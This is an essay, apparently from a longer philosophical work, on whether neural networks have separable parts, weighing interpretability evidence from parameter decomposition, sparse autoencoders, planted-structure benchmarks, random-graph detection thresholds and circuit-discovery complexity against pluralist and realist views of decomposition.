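In the top row, s equals f, so the method reports parts equally often whether or not they exist, and neither its successes nor its failures are evidence about whether they do. This can be true even of a method that often succeeds, such as one that reports parts in 60 per cent of networks that have them and 60 per cent of networks that don't. Heap and colleagues found, for example, that dictionary items from random networks can score about as well as those from trained ones.

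In a 2009 paper, the philosopher Elliott Sober tested the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" by comparing how probable an observation is under each hypothesis. Suppose a palaeontologist has one chance in a thousand of finding a fossil of some intermediate species if it existed, and no chance if it didn't. Finding nothing then has probability 0.999 if the species existed and 1 if it didn't, so the slogan is strictly false, but the evidence is too weak to matter. Sober also uses the astronomer Arthur Eddington's example of a fishing net that can't catch fish smaller than its holes. An empty net is no evidence about small fish. For a failed decomposition, the probability of failure if parts exist, divided by its probability if they don't, is (1 − s)/(1 − f), where s is the chance that the method finds parts that exist and f is the chance that it reports parts when there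 are none. With f at 0.1, the ratio is 0.44 when s is 0.6 and 0.06 when s is 0.95.

The starting probability also matters. Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as decomposing the network, proposing what each part does, and then testing the proposals. If the tests go badly, they recommend improving the decomposition or the proposals. This may be a good way to organize research, but both responses assume that the network has parts. Assuming this amounts to setting p to 1, and the formula then gives 1 however many searches fail.

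A failure also counts only against the kind of part that the method can detect. Suppose the researcher gives a probability of 0.4 to parts that are directions, 0.3 to parts of some other kind, and 0.3 to no parts. Her method detects directions 95 per cent of the time, but detects parts of the other kind only 10 per cent of the time, which is also its false alarm rate. After a failure, the probability of directions falls to 0.04, while the other two probabilities rise to 0.48 each. The probability that the network has parts of *some* kind is still 0.52.

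### When several searches fail

If three searches with s = 0.6 fail independently, the probability that the network has parts falls from 0.7 to 0.17. But if the three methods always succeed or fail together, the probability falls only to 0.51, because the second and third failures add no evidence. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how much the methods' failures overlap, and the number of failures is a poor measure of it. Four designs of sparse autoencoder that all look for sparsely active single directions will probably miss many of the same parts.

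Physicists sometimes use a similar argument to defend a theory, such as string theory, pointing out that nobody has found a good alternative despite years of trying. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger analysed this "no alternatives argument" in 2015, treating the number of existing alternatives as unknown. If there are few, scientists are more likely to find none, and the theory is more likely to be right. Under these assumptions, a failure to find alternatives can support the theory. But scientists may also fail because the problem is too hard for them, and the more plausible this is, the weaker the support.

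The same reasoning applies if we replace alternative theories with acceptable divisions of a network. On the ontological reading, the number of such divisions is zero. If a search has an independent 20 per cent chance of finding each division, its detection rate is 0.2 when there is one division and about 0.89 when there are ten (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A failed search is therefore much stronger evidence against the existence of parts when the computation, like parity, could be divided in many ways than when it could be divided correctly in only one.

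Repeated failures are weaker evidence against parts if the parts might be hard to find. Suppose that, if parts exist, they are equally likely to be easy to find (s = 0.95) or hard to find (s = 0.25). The average detection rate is 0.6, so one failure gives 0.51 as before. After three failures, however, the probability of parts is about 0.40, compared with 0.17 when the detection rate is fixed at 0.6. If parts do exist, they are now almost certainly the hard kind, so another failure with a similar method would be unsurprising.

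### Testing methods on systems with known parts

Researchers can't measure a method's detection rate on networks whose parts are unknown, because they can't tell a miss from a correct negative result. They need systems with known parts, which they usually get by building the parts in, an approach called *planted structure*.

In an early test of this kind, *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated MOS 6502, a processor with about 3,500 transistors that ran early home computers and game consoles. Its designers had given it distinct parts, including registers that store numbers and a unit that does arithmetic. The researchers, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, treated three video games, including *Donkey Kong*, as the "behaviours" to explain.

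Jonas and Kording switched off each transistor in turn. A little under half of the transistors made no difference to any game, and about as many stopped all three. A few stopped only one game. Each of these does some small operation that happens to matter for that game, so it would be careless to call one a "*Donkey Kong* transistor", just as it would be wrong to say that the resistor in Gregory's radio exists to suppress humming. Jonas and Kording also analyzed the wiring, the correlations between transistors, and patterns in their activity over time. Some of these analyses detected real structure, such as the chip's clock signals, but they didn't reveal how the chip organizes its processing.

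It would have been wrong to conclude from these results that the chip was integrated. But one chip isn't enough to estimate how often the methods find parts that exist, and its parts differ from any that training is likely to produce.

Later tests use neural networks. Tracr, which Lindner, Kramár and colleagues published in 2023, converts a short program into the weights of a transformer. Particular attention heads or layers of neurons carry out each step of the program, such as counting how often a word has occurred. Researchers therefore know what each part does before they test a method on the network. But these networks are unusually tidy, with many weights at zero and a separate direction for each variable.

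In InterpBench, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to make the test more realistic by training networks to carry out the steps of a chosen program in designated components. They train each network so that swapping a designated component's activations between inputs, as in causal abstraction, changes the output as the same swap in the program would. Training also penalizes any effect of the other components on the output. The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary network, but the researchers still choose which components carry out which steps. A method that does well on this kind of benchmark may still miss parts that are spread across many components.

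A small benchmark gives only a rough estimate of the detection rate, even if it is fair. Suppose a method finds the planted parts in 12 of 20 networks. The estimated detection rate is 0.6, but a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.78. With p = 0.7 and f = 0.1, the probability of parts after a failure could be anywhere from 0.61 to 0.36 across that interval. The benchmark also needs networks without the planted parts to measure f.

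### Splitting a network's weights

Parameter decomposition illustrates both the value and the difficulty of these tests, because researchers developed each version partly by checking it against known structure. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. It treats all of a network's weights as one long list θ and looks for a set of lists of the same length, called *components*, that add up to it:

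θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C.

The earlier network that stores two features as h = x₁ − x₂ shows what such a split looks like. Its weights, [1, −1], are the sum of two components, [1, 0] and [0, −1]. The first component alone gives the same result as the full network when only x₁ is present, and the second does when only x₂ is present. Singular value decomposition can't find this split because it never returns more components than the rank of the matrix, and a matrix with a single row has rank 1 at most.

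A list of weights can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, so Braun and colleagues impose three requirements. The components must be *faithful*, meaning that they add up to the original weights. They must be *minimal*, meaning that the network needs as few of them as possible for any one input. And they must be *simple*, meaning that each spans few layers and has low rank, so its matrices respond to only a few input directions and write to only a few output directions.

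The method trains the components to meet these requirements. For each input, it estimates how much each component matters using gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a tiny change in the weights. It then runs the network with only the components that have the highest estimates and adjusts them to bring the output closer to the original network's. Separate penalties push the sum of the components towards θ and keep each component simple. The researcher has to choose how many components to keep.

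A decomposition can add up to the right weights and reproduce the network's outputs yet reveal nothing about the network. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Someone could invent a separate component for every training example that produces the right output for that example and nothing else useful, then add one last component, equal to the network's weights θ minus the sum of the others, to make the total correct. The result would be a lookup table. To exclude such cases, the researchers require that the output stay nearly unchanged when the supposedly unused components are removed, wholly or partly and in any combination. The invented components fail this test because they interfere with one another unless all the unused ones are removed together.

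### How well the method recovers known parts

Braun and colleagues first tested the method on the toy model of superposition described earlier. The known parts are the columns of W, one for each feature. With five features in two dimensions, the average cosine similarity between a true column and the closest component was 0.998, where 1 means they point in the same direction. With 40 features in ten dimensions, it was 0.996. The components were about 11 per cent too short in the first case and 6 per cent in the second. The five-feature case was "very brittle" and needed an adjustment that didn't help elsewhere.

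Another test used a network with 100 inputs and one layer of 50 neurons, trained to output x + ReLU(x) for each input. Because there were more functions than neurons, each neuron had to contribute to several functions. The method found a component for each function. To check the components, Braun and colleagues switched off half of them at random. The output changed little if they spared the components for the active inputs, and much more if they didn't. But some components also helped compute a second function. The results were similar but slightly less clean when the 50 neurons were spread over two layers.

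The most revealing case for estimating a detection rate is a network that the researchers wrote by hand. It computes four functions of a number x, each a constant plus a sine and a cosine wave. Four control bits determine which functions it adds to the output. Each function has ten neurons that no other function uses, usually spread across two layers. The network is therefore separable even if only groups of neurons count as parts.

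The method nevertheless had trouble with this network. Small changes in the training settings caused large changes in the result, and Braun and colleagues present a "cherry-picked" example from many runs. In that example, each component mostly captures one function, but some components contain weights that don't exist in the original network, and some of the output weights for two functions ended up in the wrong components. They suggest the method may have trouble because the network wasn't trained, or because the method's simplicity penalty discourages weights that stand alone in a layer.

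It is hard to say what s should be here. The researchers could recognize the best run because they knew which parts had been planted. With an unknown network, they would have had conflicting results and no way to choose among them. A detection rate therefore has to describe the whole procedure, including how a researcher chooses the settings and which run to believe. If she makes those choices by comparing the results with the planted parts, she can't use the resulting success rate for networks where she can't make that comparison.

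The number of test systems matters too. Braun and colleagues report success in three main settings. Even if these had been a random sample, a method with a true detection rate of 0.37 would succeed in all three about 5 per cent of the time.

### Later versions

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* reduced the computation the method needs and made it less sensitive to its settings. The new version splits each weight matrix into rank-1 matrices, called *subcomponents*, which researchers can later group into larger components. To estimate how far each subcomponent can be removed for a given input, it uses a small trained network instead of gradients. During training, it removes subcomponents by random amounts within the predicted limits and penalizes any change in the output.

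On the toy model of superposition, this version recovered the columns with a cosine similarity of 1.000 and almost exactly the right length. In the five-feature case, it used only five of its 20 available subcomponents and left the others close to zero. This is some evidence that it doesn't produce extra parts, at least in this network. It also succeeded on a harder variant with an extra matrix in the middle, where the earlier method failed, and on a version of the 100-function task spread over three layers.

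The two versions gave different results for the original 100-function network. Both split its input weights into 100 parts, one for each function. The earlier method also split the output weights into about 100 parts, while the later one split them into 50 subcomponents that were always active together and so seemed to form a single part. The researchers had been unsure beforehand which answer was right, but they now favour the single part and attribute the earlier result to a poor choice of how many components to keep. However, the later method also split the output weights into about 100 pieces when its penalty for using many subcomponents was too high.

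So even in a small network built for testing, the researchers knew the task but not how the trained network performed it. If the single-part account is correct, the earlier apparent success was partly a false positive.

Bushnaq and colleagues then scaled the approach to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. In their version, an adversary searches for the removals that damage the output most, instead of choosing them at random. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents across 24 weight matrices. About 10,000 remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 at each position in a text. Many were active on a recognizable category of text, and those in the attention layers typically spanned several heads.

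Whether this counts as finding the model's parts depends on how much loss of performance one tolerates. The decomposed model predicted text almost as well as the original when every subcomponent was switched on. But when only the subcomponents with some predicted importance for each input were on, it did about as well as the original had after 12 per cent of its training.

The removal test gave mixed results. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the original and altered predictions using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence was 0.83 when the adversary had 20 steps to improve its choice of removals, but it reached 40 with 320 steps. So removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents drastically changes the output.

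Bushnaq and colleagues would like a more robust decomposition, but they argue against demanding complete robustness. Circuits that are inactive on an input can still add a little noise, and an adversary may be able to combine many of these small effects into a large one. A very strict test would therefore reject some decompositions that accurately describe what the network normally does.

This choice affects both s and f. A stricter standard makes a success stronger evidence for parts and a failure weaker evidence against them. Suppose a strict test has s = 0.3 and f = 0.01, a lenient one has s = 0.8 and f = 0.4, and we start at p = 0.7. Failing the strict test lowers the probability of parts to 0.62, while failing the lenient one lowers it to 0.44. Passing the strict test raises the probability to 0.99, while passing the lenient one raises it to 0.82.

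### From planted parts to trained networks

A method's detection rate on planted structure applies to a trained network only if the planted structure resembles any structure in the trained network in the ways that affect the method. There are reasons to think the measured rate could be either too high or too low for a trained network.

The rate may be too low. The hand-written network may have been difficult because it wasn't trained, and very small networks can be difficult because their features interfere so much. Braun and colleagues had fewer problems with their settings in larger toy models, and suspect that this sensitivity to settings may decrease with scale.

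It may also be too high, because test networks often satisfy the method's assumptions. Parameter decomposition assumes that a network's mechanisms combine by adding their weights. Braun and colleagues found that this approximately held in all their toy models, but consider it an open empirical question for real ones. Bushnaq and colleagues also assume that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms equally on every input. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes a variant meant to reconstruct gradients instead of weights, but it still looks for directions in weight space that are each used on few inputs. If a trained network lacks such directions, all these methods could fail.

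Redundancy is one known reason a search misses parts. A language model turns its scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, whose output barely changes once one score is far ahead. A lead of 10 over a single alternative already gives the right answer a probability of 0.99995, so if two mechanisms each contribute a lead of 10, removing either one hardly changes the output. A method designed to use as few parts as possible will tend to leave one out.

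*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) tests this with a toy model that contains redundant mechanisms by design. The decomposition missed many of the subcomponents in the attention layers, and equivalents of those it found were still in the leftover weights. The study also examined a decomposition for Python code that uses the numpy and pandas libraries, which seemed to capture everything relevant, and one for the web-design language CSS, which preliminary evidence suggested had missed some redundant mechanisms. The check covers only a small fraction of the subcomponents. Still, the experiments on self-repair showed that language models often contain backups, so a rate measured on networks without them is probably too high.

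A single subcomponent can also contain several parts. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a theoretical network in which 64 small circuits share layers only 21 neurons wide, with just one circuit active at a time. The circuits fall into groups of eight, and each group sums to a rank-1 matrix. Splitting a group doesn't reduce the number of active subcomponents, so a method that minimizes only that number could report eight parts instead of 64. The newer method also penalizes subcomponents that are active too often, which favors splitting such groups. Bushnaq and colleagues still saw signs of the problem in their language model, where some subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations.

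A test network may not contain the structure it was built to test. The 100-function network was supposed to show how a network can compute more functions than it has neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the network's good performance to an unintended mixing of its inputs. Its advantage over a network that handles only 50 of the functions grew with the strength of this mixing and disappeared without it. If a method finds 100 neat parts in this network, those parts may match the researchers' description of the task better than they match the network's computation.

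A high detection rate on planted networks can lose most of its value if it's unclear whether the rate applies to the trained network. For example, a method might have s = 0.95 on planted networks, with an even chance that the trained network resembles them and s = 0.3 if it doesn't. The average is then 0.625, so a failure lowers the probability of parts from 0.7 to about 0.49, instead of 0.11. A researcher can reduce this uncertainty by planting parts in a network much like the one she wants to study, and measuring how quickly s falls as she makes them more redundant, overlapping and widely spread.

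### Groups that leave almost no trace

All these problems concern particular methods, and a better method might solve them. But in some systems, no method can detect planted parts. The clearest example comes from the mathematics of random graphs, which consist of points and the links between them.

Suppose someone takes a large number n of points and secretly assigns each to one of two groups by tossing a coin. They then link each pair with probability a/n if both points are in the same group and b/n if they are in different groups. With a = 5 and b = 1, a point has on average 2.5 links within its group and 0.5 to the other. With a = 4 and b = 2, the averages are 2 and 1. An investigator who sees only the finished graph tries to divide the points into groups that match the secret assignment better than chance.

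In very large graphs, this is possible only if

(a − b)² > 2(a + b).

The physicists Decelle, Krzakala, Moore and Zdeborová predicted this threshold in 2011, and Mossel, Neeman and Sly, and separately Massoulié, later proved the main results. When a = 5 and b = 1, the left side is 16 and the right side is 12, so an efficient algorithm can detect the groups. When a = 4 and b = 2, the left side is 4 and the right side is still 12, so every algorithm fails, however long it runs, even though two-thirds of the links are within groups.

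To see where the threshold comes from, suppose we learn which group one point belongs to. This gives a hint about its neighbours' groups, and the hint weakens by a factor of (a − b)/(a + b) with each further link. Each point leads on average to (a + b)/2 new ones, so there are more hints to combine as they get weaker. The total information grows with distance if the number of new points per point times the square of the weakening factor is more than 1, which is equivalent to the threshold. For the two graphs, this product is 3 × (4/6)² = 1.33 and 3 × (2/6)² = 0.33.

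The investigator can't even reliably tell whether there are planted groups. In a large graph with a = 4 and b = 2, the expected number of triangles is about 4.67, compared with 4.5 in a graph with equally many links and no groups. The actual number typically varies by about two either way, so this difference is useless in practice. Larger patterns don't help much either. The calculations of Mossel, Neeman and Sly imply that no method's detection rate exceeds its false-alarm rate by more than about five percentage points. With f = 0.1 and s = 0.15, a failed search lowers the probability of groups only from 0.70 to 0.69.

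### Does the second graph still have groups?

In one sense the graph obviously has parts, because somebody assigned every point to a group and the assignment affected which links were formed. A record of the coin tosses would show which group each point was in. But the groups have no further effect once the links are in place, and the finished graph is almost indistinguishable from one made without groups.

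The planted groups aren't even a very good way to divide the graph. A third of the links run between them, while a random graph with as many links but no groups can be divided into equal halves with no more than about 27 per cent of its links between the halves. (If we keep a random 46 per cent of the links, the graph breaks into pieces that we can sort into two halves with no links between them. When we add back the other 54 per cent, about half of those, or 27 per cent of all the links, run between the halves.) The two kinds of graph are so similar that the planted graph almost certainly has such a division too. That division would be meaningless, but it would be better than the planted groups by Simon's measure of interaction within and between parts.

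So it seems more accurate to call the groups part of the graph's history than part of its present structure. The ontological reading is about present structure, specifically whether a division keeps interaction low and reproduces the computation. If a network had separate modules during training that later merged without a trace, that history wouldn't make the network separable now.

The comparison is limited because a neural network is much more than a pattern of links. Its weights differ in strength, and an experimenter can give it new inputs and change its activations. If two groups of neurons have different jobs, some intervention should affect those jobs differently, even if the groups can't be identified from the wiring. A part that no possible observation or intervention could distinguish would have no distinct job in any useful sense. The threshold is therefore a reason for caution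 when inferring parts from connections alone, but it does not show that networks contain functional parts that nobody could detect.

### Parts that are too expensive to find

Between these extremes are parts that leave enough evidence but that nobody can find in a reasonable time. Suppose the graph has k equally large groups instead of two. Efficient algorithms can detect the groups if (a − b)² is greater than k(a + (k − 1)b). With five or more groups, detection remains possible in principle for some graphs below this threshold, for example by checking every assignment of points to groups. But five groups and 100 points already allow about 10⁷⁰ assignments. No known efficient algorithm works for these graphs, and many experts believe none exists, though nobody has proved it.

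In this case, the graph differs from one without groups, and an investigator with unlimited computing power could tell them apart. With limited computing power, s is close to f, so a failed search is almost no evidence against the groups' existence.

Something similar may happen in interpretability. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham studied how hard it is to find circuits in simple networks of neurons. A circuit here is a smaller network inside the full one responsible for some behaviour. One task is to find the smallest circuit that gives the same output as the full network. Checking every candidate quickly becomes impossible, since there are about 3 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 neurons from 1,000.

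Adolfi and colleagues prove that many such tasks are intractable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case efficiently unless some widely held beliefs in computer science are false. Many remain intractable even if the network or circuit is small in certain respects, or if an approximate answer is enough.

Other tasks are easier, such as finding a circuit that works and contains at least one neuron it can't do without. A researcher can remove neurons from the full network in a fixed order until the behaviour disappears, then restore the last one removed. The resulting circuit works, but fails without that neuron. Binary search can find such a circuit in about ten tests for 1,000 neurons. But the circuit may contain many unnecessary neurons, so it is a much weaker explanation than the smallest working circuit.

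These results concern the worst case. A task can be intractable in general and still be easy for the networks that training produces, just as people solve many practical scheduling problems whose general form is intractable. The results also concern circuits made of neurons, and other kinds of part may be easier or harder to find. But the results rule out any method that is guaranteed to find the smallest circuit in every network with a practical amount of computation. A researcher whose search finds no small circuit therefore needs evidence about how her method performs on similar networks.

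In a 2009 paper on computer simulation, the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process *epistemically opaque* to someone at a given time if she doesn't know all the steps that matter for understanding or justifying its result. In the more extreme case, he calls it *essentially* opaque to her because her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all. Most large networks are opaque to everyone at present. Whether any are essentially opaque to humans depends on what humans can learn with instruments and computers.

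Whether a process is opaque depends partly on who is investigating it. If the only good division of a network has a million parts, the network may be essentially opaque to a person but not to a machine that can keep track of them all, even though its parts are the same in either case. So even a proof that humans could never find a network's parts would not show that it had none. It would support a version of the method-limit reading in which no improvement in technique could remove the limit.

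## If several decompositions fit equally well, is there a fact about the parts?

On both the ontological reading and the method-limit reading, whether a network has parts is a fact that researchers can get right or wrong. A *pluralist* about parts rejects this assumption and holds that what counts as a part depends on what someone wants to explain. On this view, a researcher who calls a network integrated claims only that no division she tried served her purpose, not that the network has no parts or that she overlooked them.

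### Against a single true decomposition

Williams and colleagues argue against what they call the "One True Decomposition", a single natural way to divide a network into parts, regardless of what one wants to explain. They think researchers assume such a division exists when they write about "ground truth" features or carving networks at their joints.

Williams and colleagues draw their main reason from biology, where researchers study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and find mechanisms at every level. One neuroscientist may treat the firing of a neuron as a simple activity of one component, while another explains it by ion channels that open and close. Neither description is more mechanistic, and which one a researcher needs depends on her question. Williams and colleagues expect the same of neural networks, where one division might help researchers control outputs and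 another might help them detect deception. They would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

In *feature splitting*, a small sparse autoencoder has one dictionary item where a larger one has several narrower items. Many researchers see this as a problem because they have no principled way to choose between the two dictionaries, but they don't have to choose if there is no true set of features.

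But the biological example isn't enough to establish pluralism, because ion channels are parts of neurons and a biologist can believe in both. Two interpretability researchers who ask different questions can also use different divisions without disagreeing. A realist has more trouble if researchers ask the same question, apply the same standard and still reach divisions that can't both be right.

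### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such conflicts in very small networks, including one that computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They call two explanations *incompatible* if both have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

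In one approach, they listed every circuit in this network, ran each with everything else removed, and kept the 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, by sorting its activations into zeros and ones. The 85 circuits had 45,543 such interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each.

In the other approach, Méloux and colleagues started with the algorithm. A program can compute XOR as "x or y, but not both", or as "x without y, or y without x". They counted 56 formulas of this sort and tested two of them with interchange interventions, which swap activations between inputs. Both algorithms passed every swap, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

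Larger networks had more explanations. With two neurons per layer, the median number was 38 for the approach that starts with circuits and 8 for the one that starts with algorithms. With five neurons per layer, the medians were 910,000 and 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

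An even smaller network shows how competing interpretations can arise:

XOR(x, y) = 3 × ReLU(x + y) − 4 × ReLU(x + y − ½).

As the number of ones in the input goes from 0 to 2, the first neuron outputs 0, 1 and 2, and the second outputs 0, ½ and 1½. If we treat the first neuron as on from 1 upwards and the second as on only at 1½, the first computes OR and the second computes AND. But we could also treat the first as on only at 2 and the second as on from ½ upwards, and then the first computes AND and the second computes OR. Under both interpretations, the network outputs 1 exactly when the OR neuron is on and the AND neuron is off, so both fit all four inputs.

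We can tell them apart by intervening on the network. Suppose we count outputs above ½ as 1 and all others as 0. If we give the network the input (0, 0) but set the second neuron to ½, the output is −2, which counts as 0. If the second neuron computed OR, then OR would be on and AND off, so the output should have been 1. If it computes AND, a value of ½ still means off, so the output should be 0, as it is. Reading the first neuron as OR and the second as AND correctly predicts the result of every swap of this kind.

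The 159 placements had already passed such swaps, but some of them may still be compatible with one another. If one layer passes the value of OR to the next unchanged, an experimenter can swap it in either layer with the same effect, and has then found one variable at two stages. Some of the 85 circuits may similarly reflect redundancy, because if either of two components is enough, each component alone and the pair together count as three circuits. The success of two different algorithms is harder to reconcile, unless the network computes XOR in both ways.

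Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would solve the problem, since researchers might then reject an entirely different explanation just for using one more neuron. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all the network's states and to justify whatever it leaves out. They also accept that someone who only wants to predict and control a network may not need a unique explanation.

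### Dictionaries that share few items

Sparse autoencoders also produce competing decompositions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two of them on one layer of Pythia-160M, each with 32,768 dictionary items. The two training runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

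The order of items in a dictionary is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to pair each item in one dictionary with an item in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They paired the items separately by encoder direction and by decoder direction. They counted an item as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42 per cent of the items were shared, and the figure was 30 per cent for dictionaries of about 131,000 items on a layer of Llama 3 8B.

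Even with nine dictionaries, about 35 per cent of the items in any one of them had no match in the other eight. Shared items were easier to interpret on average, but many unshared ones were interpretable too. For example, one dictionary had an item for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The item paired with it in another dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide activation space, rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

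This disagreement supports pluralism only if it doesn't come from poor training. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a theorem that helps separate the two explanations. It says that a dictionary trained on all the data and one trained on a random part of it will approach the same items as the data grows, under four conditions:

- Both runs have the same training objective.
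- With enough data, the measured loss approaches the true loss.
- Training finds the best dictionary for the data.
- The objective has only one best dictionary, apart from the order of its items.

If several dictionaries meet the training objective equally well, even with enough data and training that doesn't get stuck, the pluralist is right, at least about that objective. If there is too little data or training gets stuck, the method is at fault. Paulo and Belrose blame training, because the loss has many *local optima*, solutions that no small change improves.

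Ghosh and colleagues also compared Gemma 2 2B dictionaries trained on less data with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2 per cent of items closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, but 29 per cent did after 50 million. Some of the disagreement between dictionaries may therefore disappear with more training data. Yet even the dictionaries trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference did, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that two dictionaries contain the same items.

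Agreement also depends on the autoencoder's design. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between ReLU autoencoders than between TopK ones, and less between larger dictionaries than between smaller ones. Earlier studies reported that more than 90 per cent of items were shared for GPT-2, but they used smaller dictionaries and a ReLU design.

### Items that split and combine

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether a dictionary could contain a network's *canonical* units. Canonical units would form a unique and complete set, and each would be atomic, meaning it contains no smaller units. They trained eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 items, on a layer of GPT-2 small.

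To test for completeness, they inserted items from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the item carries information the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the dictionary now represents the same thing twice. When they compared the two smallest dictionaries, 657 of the 1,536 items in the larger one had no close counterpart in the smaller one, including an item for the phrase "make sure".

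To test whether the items in an autoencoder's dictionary could be broken down further, researchers trained a second autoencoder on the dictionary's 49,152 directions. It rebuilt each direction from four "meta-items" on average. An item for Albert Einstein split into meta-items for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of an item's meta-items, a language model picked the right item from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

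Leask and colleagues attribute such combinations to the sparsity penalty. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six items can describe a blue square as "blue" plus "square", while a dictionary of nine can have one item for each combination. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions, each with strength 1, the penalty is 2λ for the two separate items but only about 1.41λ for the combined one, so training can favour combinations even if the network treats colour and shape separately.

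The evidence that items split is incomplete, because the meta-items explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the item directions. The Einstein item may contain something that its meta-items don't capture. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend choosing a dictionary size that suits the task.

### Different descriptions of one structure

A realist can accept these results if the different decompositions describe the same structure. Sometimes one is a finer version of another, as when one dictionary lists three colours and three shapes and another lists their nine combinations. We can translate between the two, but there may still be a fact about which division the network uses. If later layers respond to blue in the same way whatever the shape, the six-item dictionary shows a regularity that the nine-item dictionary obscures. If a later neuron responds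 only to blue squares, the combination has a distinct role, and the network may have both kinds of part at different stages.

Other decompositions are related by a *symmetry*, a change that doesn't affect what the network computes. For example, we can double all the weights going into a ReLU neuron, along with any constant it adds, and halve the weights coming out. The list of weights changes, but the network's outputs don't, and nobody would say that the two lists describe different parts.

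A symmetry can also affect which directions we identify as parts. The matrix W from earlier tripled inputs along one direction and left them unchanged along another, which singled out those two directions. Suppose instead that a layer triples its inputs in every direction. Any two perpendicular directions are then independent parts. One researcher might report (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both would be right, because the layer treats every direction in the plane the same way and the choice of axes is only a convention.

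Something similar may explain part of the disagreement between dictionaries. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues showing that the items that change with the random seed contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and lie in low-dimensional spaces that reappear in other runs. If so, the dictionaries share the same spaces but describe them with different axes. A researcher who counts whole spaces as parts would then find more agreement than one who compares single directions.

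### What independent methods detect

Wimsatt (1994), in *The Ontology of Complex Systems*, gives a criterion for what is real that doesn't require a single true decomposition. He calls something *robust* if we can detect, measure, derive or produce it in several independent ways. If three independent methods each have a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is 2.7 per cent. Robustness never gives certainty, but it helps scientists tell real things from artefacts. It also allows things at many levels to be real, so Wimsatt can agree with Williams and colleagues that no level is privileged.

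The methods have to be independent, which is often hard to establish. In Wimsatt's example, newer intelligence tests seemed to confirm older ones, but the designers had selected questions partly for their agreement with the older tests. Paulo and Belrose discuss a similar case in interpretability research, a study that matched dictionary items across neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. They learned from the developers that every autoencoder in the collection had started from the same random seed, and they think the positive results probably depend on this.

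Two dictionaries that differ only in their random seed are not very independent, because they have the same data, design and objective, so both could contain the same artefact. Agreement between a dictionary and a decomposition of the model's weights would be better evidence of a real part.

Disagreement is also hard to interpret, as Wimsatt's discussion of the mesosome shows. Biologists once thought that this structure, seen in bacteria under the electron microscope, was an organelle. It appeared after several different treatments, but its size and number varied with the preparation in ways that made no sense for an organelle. By the mid-1980s, researchers knew how to produce or avoid mesosomes and had strong evidence that they were folds in the cell membrane caused by the preparation. Without a similar explanation of where a dictionary item came from, a researcher who finds it in only one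 run can't tell whether it is an artefact of that run or something the other runs failed to detect.

### Does a network contain its own explanation?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a stronger form of realism. According to their *Explanatory View Hypothesis*, neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. They call the ideal explanation of a network's behaviour, in terms of the structures it has learned, its *ur-explanation*. They hold that it is unique, and that a researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation.

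Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt the *no-miracles argument* from the philosophy of science, which holds that the success of science would be a miracle if our best theories weren't at least approximately true. They first argue that because the network makes accurate predictions about new cases, its representations probably correspond to real structure in the data. They then apply the same reasoning to a researcher's explanation of the network. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation correctly predicted the activations in each layer and survived interventions without approximately matching the ur-explanation.

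The argument gives some reason to think that a successful explanation isn't completely wrong. But it doesn't show that the explanation is the only correct one, because it gives no reason to prefer one of two equally successful rivals. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which have different basic quantities but make the same predictions.

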